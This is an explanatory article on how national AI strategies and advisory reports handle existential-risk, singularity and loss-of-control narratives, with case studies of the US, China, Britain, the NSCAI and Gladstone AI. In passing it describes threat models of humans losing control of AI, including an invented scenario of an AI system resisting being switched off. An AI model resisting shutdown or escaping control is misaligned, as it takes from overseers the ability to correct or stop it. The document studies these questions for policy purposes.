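# How national AI strategies handle existential-risk and singularity narratives in public policy

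## What are existential-risk and singularity narratives, and what is a national AI strategy?

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), an existential-risk narrative is an account of how advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A singularity narrative is an account of AI that improves itself so fast that the world changes beyond prediction. People tell it as a promise, a warning or a race between nations. A national AI strategy is a government's official statement of its aims for AI and how it will pursue them. The narratives came to governments largely from mathematicians, science-fiction writers and philosophers, and more recently from the companies that build AI.

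### What the terms mean

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as a risk that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the drastic and permanent loss of what that life could have become. A stable world regime that permanently blocked all further progress would therefore count, even if everybody survived.

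Bostrom puts such risks ahead of others because of the number of future lives at stake. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. This calculation counts a future life as equal to a present one, which Bostrom states as an assumption. It also needs a probability, and he concedes that estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. That gives an official who wants a measured probability before spending money a reason not to act on the argument. Bostrom replies that not knowing the risk doesn't make us safe, just as even an empty cave is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside.

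Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it more strictly as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that the criteria for AGI keep changing, and they propose a fixed test. It compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%; much stronger models have come out since. Few governments that talk about AGI name any test for it, so it is often unclear what they would count as AGI.

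Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A group mostly at Google DeepMind sets the bar higher: for Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a superintelligent system outdoes large organisations of people. (The US executive branch's "Super Intelligence", its official term since September 2026 for AI of every kind, is something else.)

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the phrase more loosely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including cases in which people still do almost all the work and AI merely helps, for instance by writing some of the code for its successor. The process has begun in Ord's sense, but the strict version is still a goal, which companies now pursue openly. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement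 Safe?* (2026) lists four firms in the field, including one named Recursive.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes ordinary malfunctions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lacks this condition and refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common and workable definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. Two governments can therefore both say they are dealing with loss of control but mean different events.

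*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies might gradually hand over decisions to AI because their rivals do the same, until they depend on the systems too much to switch them off. A single person might release a dangerous system on purpose. Automated research might also advance faster than its safeguards.

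Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the scenarios as weakly plausible and concludes that governments should keep watching for the abilities that would make them possible.

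### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the central argument in 1965. He reasoned that a machine able to far surpass every intellectual activity of any person could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many later warnings about AI elaborate on.

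Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working there. Vinge noted that John von Neumann, a founder of computing, had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, in a conversation that the mathematician Stan Ulam later paraphrased. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman intelligence.

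The inventor Ray Kurzweil recast the singularity as mostly good news. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), bases the forecast on exponential growth in information technology, of which self-improving AI is only a part. Kurzweil writes that people will merge with their machines and live as long as they want. He dated the singularity to 2045, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*.

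In mathematics the word has an exact meaning, which Ord explains with a simple model. Let *A* be the capability of AI, and let it grow at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

where *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the last. If *r* is greater than 1, the doublings come faster and faster. With *r* = 2, and with *A* and *k* both starting at 1, the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so that capability would pass every finite level before the first year was out. That vertical wall is the singularity.

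Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become truly vertical. That would require the generation time, his term for the time it takes to build a better system and put it to work on the next, to shrink rapidly towards zero. He objects that physical processes limit how short it can get. Kurzweil also writes that growth will stay finite and only look vertical. So a government that dismisses the singularity because nothing grows to infinity is rejecting a claim that hardly anyone makes. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports, however, that researchers remain divided on whether AI could improve a great deal in too short a time for institutions to react.

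### One premise, three policy stories

I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil share the premise that AI may soon surpass people, but this premise does not settle what a government should do. To decide that, a government needs a frame, which is a way of presenting an issue that selects its causes, dangers and remedies. Three frames recur.

The narrative that treats AI as a danger to be prevented starts from the speed of its progress. Ord argues that AI self-improvement might be very dangerous for several reasons. It would probably speed up the growth of AI's abilities more than safety research or society's capacity to respond. A single system with the wrong goals could corrupt every system after it. Bigger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful ones. The remedies that follow are restraints, such as close monitoring, monthly limits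 on capability gains, enforced pauses, or outright bans on some methods.

The same premise can be presented as a benefit to be hastened, which makes delay the main harm. If superhuman AI would cure diseases and lengthen lives, every year without it harms people it could have helped. Kurzweil's book is the best-known version of this argument, but the idea appears earlier in the work of Good, who also supplied the mechanism for the danger narrative. In the first line of the abstract to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

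In the race story, the threat is that another country will develop advanced AI first. Vinge named physical extinction as one possible result of the singularity but still thought prohibition useless, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Someone who believes the race story can therefore fully accept the danger story and go faster because of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

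Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also examine policies that correspond roughly to these stories, and reject them all. A voluntary moratorium would fail, they argue, because militaries want the abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. A single government project to build superintelligence first would be visible from space and would invite sabotage. A hands-off policy would leave dangerous tools available to terrorists. The hands-off policy fits its story least well, because its supporters, as the three describe them, treat AI as just another computer application. People may support such a policy because they expect extraordinary things from AI or because they expect nothing unusual, so it is poor evidence of what a government believes.

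Some people reject the premise of both narratives. Genewein and colleagues cite the view that AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. A government that agrees would think predictions of extinction and utopia both overstate AGI's effects.

### Government documents and whom they bind

Governments state their views on AI in forms that differ widely in legal force. No court will enforce a speech, but officials can learn from it what the leader cares about, and a leader who later does the opposite can be embarrassed.

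A national strategy carries more weight, because ministries normally have to agree on the text and then answer for it. Its promises still need funding, though, and a new government can drop them. Strategies also differ in scope. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) distinguish a plan for AI technology from a strategy for a whole country going through a transformation caused by AI. They consider the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 valuable work of the first, narrower kind. Leaving out risks to human survival is harder to justify in the broader kind of strategy than in a technology plan.

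A risk register lists risks and gives each one's priority, the people responsible for it and the plans for reducing it. A national register can require government departments to prepare for the risks it lists, but it places no duty on AI companies.

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has legal force inside the executive branch if it rests on a power from the Constitution or Congress. The next president can cancel it with a signature. It often affects companies indirectly, for example when agencies change their purchasing requirements.

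Only a statute, a law passed by a legislature, can create new duties for companies that last until the legislature repeals them or a court strikes them down. One example is California's Senate Bill 53, which, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, requires developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to report loss of control as a "critical safety incident."

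Some texts fall in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the EU's Code of Practice non-binding, while *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes companies as required to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. Both descriptions have a basis, because companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act, the law behind it, requires makers of the most powerful models to address systemic risks, and following the Code is one way to show compliance.

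### Five steps of response, and a separate question of stance

The same worry can appear in a speech or a statute, so it helps to grade a government's response on a five-step scale.

| Step | What the government has done about the risk |
|---|---|
| 1. Silence | No official text raises it. |
| 2. Mention | An official text names it but gives nobody a task. |
| 3. Study | The government has ordered or paid for research, an inquiry or an assessment. |
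| 4. A body with a mandate | A standing office has the risk in its official remit. |
| 5. Binding rules | The law obliges AI developers or users to do something about it. |

The same type of document can fall on different steps. An executive order that calls for a report from an agency counts as study, while one that sets up an office to deal with the risk counts as a body with a mandate. The steps don't measure success, since an office may have no staff and a regulator may never enforce its rule. Many governments have a reason to pause at study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may produce useless rules, but waiting for proof may allow serious harm.

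The grade also depends on the risk being assessed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity. A country may therefore have an active AI institute and still rank low on loss of control.

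A government's stance is a separate matter. It may accept that the danger is real, deny it, or adopt superintelligence as a goal. It can also accept the danger and still adopt the goal, as in the race story.

Arvenia, an invented country, publishes an eighty-page AI strategy that calls human extinction from AI "a serious concern" in one sentence. The budget gives 400 million to data centres and nothing to reducing the risk. Newspapers report that Arvenia has recognised existential risk, and they are right that it accepts the narrative, but its response is only a mention. In a neighbouring country, a minister tells parliament that extinction is science fiction, yet the product-safety law requires developers to report any AI system that resists being switched off. That government rejects the narrative but has binding rules on loss of control. A year later, Arvenia opens an office with 300 staff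 to build superintelligence before its neighbour does. It has now adopted superintelligence as a goal, but its response is still a mention, step 2, because nobody in the new office has the job of dealing with the danger.

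## How often, and in what terms, do national AI strategies mention these risks?

More than 60 countries had launched a national AI strategy by January 2025, according to *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an article in the Singaporean civil-service journal ETHOS. Researchers who compare these strategies have mostly studied other topics, so it is hard to say how many mention human extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Their results suggest that these dangers take up very little space. Three early documents, from the United States, China and Britain, show more clearly what terms governments used.

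### What the comparative studies measured

Antoine and Chalmers (2026), in *How countries write their AI futures*, scored the latest flagship strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring doesn't depend on keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even if their vocabulary differs. The results did not support the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models. Germany shares a group with Saudi Arabia, and China with India and Japan. Existential risk is not one of the eight themes, so a warning about AGI could at most have raised a country's score for ethics or regulation, where it would be indistinguishable from a paragraph on privacy.

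Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated strategies high, medium or low on six attributes. QUT's summary of the 34-country study, *Leveraging national AI strategies for business growth*, lists the attributes as data management, algorithmic management, AI governance, capacity development, industry focus and public service orientation. Here too, a warning of extinction would be counted only as part of "AI governance", if at all.

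Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023), in *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, used an algorithm to find the topics in the national plans of 54 countries, rather than categories fixed beforehand, which can miss whatever lies outside them. The algorithm, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The researchers built several such models and kept the topics that the models had in common. For seven topics, they print the ten most typical words. These seventy entries include "tourism", "startup" and "agriculture", but no word for extinction, superintelligence or loss of control; the closest is "cybersecurity". When they added 167 papers from ministries, agencies and commissions, words such as "attack", "harm" and "liability" appeared, but alongside "vendor", "bias" and "compensation".

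This is weaker evidence than it seems that the strategies omit these risks. If 60 words of a 30,000-word strategy were about AGI, they would make up 0.2% of the text, far too little to form a topic, and a method that keeps only shared topics would probably discard them anyway. In the study's own foreword, David Bray, a fellow of the Stimson Center, warns that it is risky to assume AI is aligned with what people want while the alignment problem (how to give AI the goals its makers intend) remains unsolved for several kinds of system. If a government's plan had included a remark that short, the algorithm would almost certainly have missed it.

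Close reading can catch such remarks, but it is practical only for a few documents. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines the rhetoric of fourteen official texts from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments present AI as an unstoppable break in history and as something the nation needs to keep up with its rivals. They then describe the future as uncertain, which creates a need for leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, since a force nobody can stop leaves a leader little to decide. Emmanuel Macron, for instance, said in 2018 that the revolution would not come in 50 or 60 years but was already under way, and then presented himself as the person to lead the response.

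In the passages that Bareis and Katzenbach quote, nobody expects AI to improve itself, though much of this sounds like the singularity narrative. The four governments share the story of an economic and military race. Even the researchers' examples of "doomsday" scenarios are the loss of billions of jobs and an international arms race. They did not set out to measure existential risk, and the American documents they studied begin in 2018, so they leave out a 2016 US report that openly discusses human extinction.

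The race story also seems to affect what governments do. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and found that the more sharply their elites perceived foreign competition in AI, the more they invested in state capacities, such as the ability to raise capital and collect data. However, Wang deliberately chose four countries that had all expanded these capacities, so the comparison is a weak test of cause and effect because it includes no government that perceived the rivalry but did not expand them.

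The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* comes closer to a count of risks. Its researchers had a language model rate more than 1,000 governance documents, from a collection as of 23 March 2026, against a standard list of AI risks. For the pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found that security flaws, privacy and transparency are among the five most covered risks, while concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems are among the five least covered. AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, another category on the list, is in neither group.

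We can infer little about national strategies from that middling ranking, because most of the documents are American and the collection consists largely of laws, regulations and standards. The model also tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a text uses governance language. In an earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the researchers discarded the finding that "governance failure" was among the most covered risks because the model had not interpreted the category well enough.

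### What a word count can and cannot show

Counting the uses of "AGI", "superintelligence" and "extinction" in official strategies would show which governments use these terms and whether they use them more than before. Mazarr and Agachi surveyed existing strategy documents with AGI and superintelligence in mind, but their aim was to draw lessons for a US strategy.

Counting mentions of these risks would not reveal a government's stance. The 2016 American report would score high on all these subjects, although it concluded that they should hardly affect policy. A government that insists on "controllable" AI without using the word AGI would score zero. The result would also depend on which document is counted. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 US AI Action Plan, and they note that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on their map. For US executive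 documents since September 2026, a count would be meaningless because "Super Intelligence" is now the official term for all AI.

### The United States, 2016

The Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, after five public workshops and a request for information that drew 161 responses, as insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recounts. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wrote about the danger directly. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints the passages. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.)

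The committee retold I. J. Good's argument and used both of its popular names, "intelligence explosion" and "singularity". It wrote that in the dystopian version, humans would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but added that many researchers expected helpful assistants and teammates instead. It then wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", a sentence that Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) highlighted on the day of publication.

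The committee reasoned, in line with the consensus among private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

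The claim that the policies are the same holds for much research, since work on making AI reliable is useful in either case. It fails for restraints such as enforced pauses or limits on capability gains, which are justified only if the danger is real. A government that expected an intelligence explosion soon would want these restraints at once, so the argument depends heavily on the forecast that human-level AI is decades away. The committee cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. That was decades away in 2016, but well within a young official's career.

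The argument also depends on a warning coming in time. Obama told the magazine *Wired* that if general intelligence emerged over three or five decades, later generations could see it coming. The committee had asked researchers what the signs would be, and one suggestion was a robot that could do all household chores as well as a person. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, a new subcommittee was to monitor such milestones. But if self-improving AI speeds up as Ord describes, a committee could have too little time to act between the last milestone and the event.

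MIRI called the report "very promising" because a government had acknowledged the problem and recommended research on it. Hibbard (2016) was more critical in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The OSTP report noted that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing, but Hibbard thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

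The report belongs at step 3 (study) on the five-step scale because the administration had held a workshop on safety and control, the committee had assessed the danger and recommended research, and someone had been assigned to monitor progress. It therefore ranks above any strategy that left out superintelligence, although it is best known for playing the subject down.

### China, 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. Singh and colleagues quote its goal of major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025, and ETHOS cites its ambition to lead the world by 2030. Bareis and Katzenbach quote passages saying that AI "will profoundly change human society" and is "a new focus of international competition".

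The control discussed at length in the same extracts is the state's control over society. AI is to give early warning of threats to infrastructure and public order, and to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". The State Council also wanted AI itself to remain safe and controllable, but its list of things to watch names employment in the near term and social ethics, rather than human survival, in the long term.

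China's plan does not mention existential risk, which places it at step 1 (silence). At most, it mentions loss of control, since the State Council asked for controllable AI without describing what losing control of it would mean. The plan describes AI as a race, but one for industrial and scientific leadership, not superintelligence. China's later statements on AI safety go much further.

### Britain, 2021

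According to ETHOS, the main aims of Britain's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 were to bring the benefits of AI to all sectors and regions and to make the public sector an exemplar of procurement and ethics. The government also wrote in it that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals do not match those of people. It gave priority to systems already in use, and assigned the Office for AI, then its AI policy unit, to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety.

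That assignment puts the strategy at step 3, level with the American report. Its practical advice was also similar, to deal with present systems first and monitor the rest. But five years earlier, the American committee had conceded that prudence called for "some attention" to superintelligence and spent most of the passage explaining why the topic should not get more, while the British government presented the concern as its own.

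Britain is also an example of what the comparative methods miss. The British government has written about AGI, but a reader could not tell this from the results of Singh and colleagues' model, which grouped the British national plan with those of India, Singapore, Malta and others. Typical words in that group include "startup", "dataset" and "deployment".

### Why most early strategies left the danger out

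Governments wrote their first AI strategies to benefit from the technology. Germany wanted "AI made in Germany" to be a mark of quality, the United Arab Emirates hoped to become an AI destination by 2031, and the Nordic countries aimed to lead in AI ethics, according to ETHOS. South Korea's aims included the happiness of its people. The strategies usually came from ministries of the economy, research or labour, or from planning bodies such as India's NITI Aayog. These bodies can fund laboratories, training and start-ups, and they tend to describe problems they can address. Security and emergency officials, who normally deal with catastrophes, had little part in writing the strategies.

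Most of the experts whom governments consulted advised against taking up the subject. MIRI collected responses sent to the White House in 2016. In one, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and asked the government not to curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". It did treat loss of control as a serious engineering problem, as it would be for any other autonomous system. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. Boeing's respondent disagreed, writing that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

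Politicians had little reason to overrule this advice. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* quotes Obama as saying that most people were worried about losing their jobs to a machine, not about the singularity.

Imitation is probably another reason national strategies tend to leave out these risks. Singh and colleagues found that governments borrow from one another's plans, and that many EU countries adopted the EU's wording on inclusion and diversity. Canada and China published their strategies in 2017, and Germany, India and the EU published theirs in 2018. A ministry that started later could draw on these earlier plans for growth, skills and ethics, but would have had to add a chapter on human survival on its own.

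## How does an advisory report become government policy, or fail to?

Warnings about human survival tend to reach governments from outside the ministries that write AI strategies. Many come in advisory reports, which commissions, contractors or expert panels write for governments that may adopt or ignore them. The outcomes vary widely. Some of one US commission's proposals became law before it finished its final report. Another report, which the State Department paid for, warned of human extinction and got no public reply.

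### The path from commission to law

Somebody in government first has to ask for the report. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) by statute in 2018. Élisabeth Borne, then France's prime minister, announced the French AI commission in September 2023, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. The British government asked one adviser, the technology investor Matt Clifford, for its report, according to Deloitte's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan*. A single bureau of the State Department commissioned the company Gladstone AI through a tender. The client's rank matters later, because a bureau cannot make other departments act on advice it has bought.

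The government's request also limits what a report addresses. Borne wanted help to put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution", and Clifford was asked to plan for the growth of AI and its use in public services. Neither request covered whether some AI might be too dangerous to build. The State Department did ask an open question, which was whether to add AI to the dangers that the bureau monitors.

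Outsiders who write an advisory report can go further than officials. In a 2016 White House report, officials discussed human extinction but advised that it should have little effect on policy. But a government can also disown what outsiders write. The first page of Gladstone's report has a disclaimer that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government.

An official response, if there is one, turns advice into commitments that journalists and legislators can check. The OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) records that Britain published Clifford's plan in January 2025 with a formal response that committed the government to acting on all 50 recommendations. Agreeing to a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, which requires a line in a budget, an order from a minister or president, or a vote in a legislature.

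Many recommendations stall there, even when politicians wrote them. The Future of Defense Task Force (2023), a group of members of the US Congress, reviewed its own 55 recommendations and judged 14 fully or nearly carried out, 34 begun or partly carried out, and 7 blocked or stuck. Adoption can also go backwards. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) tracks the 82 recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to improve cyber defence. It found about 35% fully implemented, down from 48% a year earlier.

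### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for why some proposals suddenly succeed after years of neglect. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on US health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently, in what he called three streams, and that governments seldom start with a problem and then look for a solution.

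Kingdon calls a condition a problem once officials come to think they should do something about it, often after a disaster or an alarming statistic. Proposals come from specialists, who may argue over them for years before any politician takes an interest. Those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and compatible with the specialists' values. Politics covers elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

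A policy window opens when a change in the problem or in politics gives advocates a chance to connect the problem, a proposal and political support. Some windows are predictable, such as the renewal of a law or the yearly budget, while others follow a crisis. Windows close quickly because the crisis fades, a sympathetic minister leaves, or officials feel they have already dealt with the matter. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" are the people who spend time, money and reputation on keeping a proposal ready for that moment.

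An advisory report usually supplies the proposal and sometimes helps define the problem, but it can't supply the political will. A weakness of the model is that anyone looking back at a success can find a policy window to explain it. Its explanations are more convincing when the evidence for each stream predates the outcome, as some of it does in these cases.

### The US National Security Commission on AI, 2021

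The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had fifteen members, led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It focused on competition with China, which Congress already took seriously. The executive summary of its *Final Report* describes a race for AI supremacy, though one unlike the space race to the moon. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the commission proposed more AI experts, more research inside and outside the Pentagon, and support for American chipmaking.

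The commissioners used the defence policy act that Congress passes every year to advance their recommendations. Several were already in the latest act when they voted to approve their final report (Defense Daily, *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*). In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the final recommendations to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021. The commission's executive director told reporters that it would spend the next six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon, focusing on getting specific proposals into the next defence act (Defense Daily, *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*). The commission didn't close until 1 October, so it had both the staff and the time to lobby for its report after delivering it, which few advisory bodies have.

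Some commissioners also had business interests in the outcome. Simonite's article, in a copy hosted on the forum of CompTIA, a technology trade association, describes how companies led by some members competed for Pentagon contracts, including one worth $10 billion. Schmidt had invested in a defence contractor. Congress may have adopted the ideas because they were good, because influential people promoted them, or because it wanted them anyway, and the record does not show which of these reasons mattered.

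Money was harder to get than legislation. The commission had called for at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence. Three years later, the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still described that sum as a level to reach "as soon as possible".

The commissioners did make one proposal about a catastrophe. They asked the United States to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The Biden administration included human control in its 2022 nuclear policy, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly endorsed the principle in November 2024. The United States could accept this restraint easily because it was already American practice.

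### Gladstone AI and the State Department, 2024

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI, began briefing US officials about AI risks in 2021. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that many officials agreed the risks were significant but told them another team was responsible. In late 2021, the brothers found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The bureau issued a tender in October 2022 and awarded the four-person company a $250,000 contract in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gladstone delivered its 247-page report on 26 February 2024.

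Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, the summary of the action plan, define catastrophic risks as running "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". They propose sixteen actions in five groups:

- Within one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and control the supply chain for AI hardware.
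- Agencies would form working groups, train officials, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans.
- The government would pay for safety research, including work on the alignment of AGI, and develop standards.
- Congress would create a regulator with the power to license frontier AI, and a system of civil and criminal liability.
- Abroad, the United States would build agreement on the risks, write safeguards into international law, found an agency to verify them and set up a supply-chain regime with its allies.

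The best-known proposal was a legal limit on the computing power a company may use to train a model. According to TIME, developers of frontier AI would need the regulator's permission to train and release a model above one threshold, and training above a second, higher threshold would be illegal. The regulator could raise the limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if dangerous abilities appeared.

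Harris and colleagues base the thresholds on a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best in existence. A regulator decides how much warning the country needs and sets the thresholds to preserve it. In the worked example, the thresholds are set so that training an equivalent of GPT-4 would take 18 months in the worst case. Many readers took the example as the proposal. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report*, the Gladstone team said that all the numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". Mowshowitz, who shares most of their concerns, answered that people would treat such numbers as a proposal anyway. He praised the plan for being concrete but found the thresholds too strict, and thought the argument would fail to persuade an informed sceptic.

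Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a threshold without some outside shock. He was right, and Congress has not created the licensing agency. The State Department did not answer TIME's questions about the report or about whether AI had joined the list of monitored risks. The government's response was to pay for the study, which is step 3 on the five-step scale. Washington did tighten controls on chip exports, one of the sixteen actions, but it had begun them in October 2022, before Gladstone had a contract.

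Kingdon's model accounts for this failure in several ways. Public concern was high, and TIME cited a poll in which 77% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. But Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, four months before Gladstone delivered its report. The order used a computing threshold to require companies to report very large training runs, not to forbid them. Officials who had just chosen this milder rule had little reason to reopen the question. The proposal also wasn't ready in Kingdon's sense. According to TIME, Harris and colleagues conceded that better algorithms might eventually let people build dangerous systems with so little computing power that limits would stop working. They also had the wrong client, since the bureau works on the spread of weapons and only Congress could create the regulator they wanted.

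The authors acted as policy entrepreneurs. Mark Beall left to start a political fundraising group, launched the day the report came out, which aimed to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024. In June, Gladstone AI (2024) released a guide for Congress that called on members to "explore" licensing, liability and whistleblower protection, a much smaller request than the one in the report. No such law passed that year. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the executive branch and Congress were again exploring federal oversight of frontier models by that month. Kingdon would have expected old proposals to gain a new audience at such a moment, though that doesn't mean anyone took them from Gladstone.

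### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, recommendation by recommendation

The clearest count comes from Britain, where the government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), states that ministers had met 38 of the 50 actions after a year. The government also published an online dashboard showing the progress of each action.

The chapter on regulation, safety and assurance bears most directly on dangerous AI. It contains eight of the fifty recommendations.

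| Clifford's recommendation | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support and expand the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) | £240 million in the 2025 spending review; over 100 researchers; 30 frontier models tested |
| Reform the rules on mining text and data to train AI | No reform; the government was still deciding after a consultation |
| Pay for regulators to build up their AI skills | Two funds, worth £3.6 million and £8.9 million |
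| Tell regulators in official guidance to enable safe AI innovation | Guidance issued |
| Create "sandboxes", where firms try out products under supervision | Some running in medicine and finance; only a call for evidence for the economy-wide version |
| Make regulators report each year on how they have enabled AI | Promised, but not yet begun |
| Support firms that check whether AI systems are trustworthy | A roadmap, a new measurement centre and an £11 million fund, due to open in spring |
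| Make fuller use of the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research centre | Overhaul still under way |

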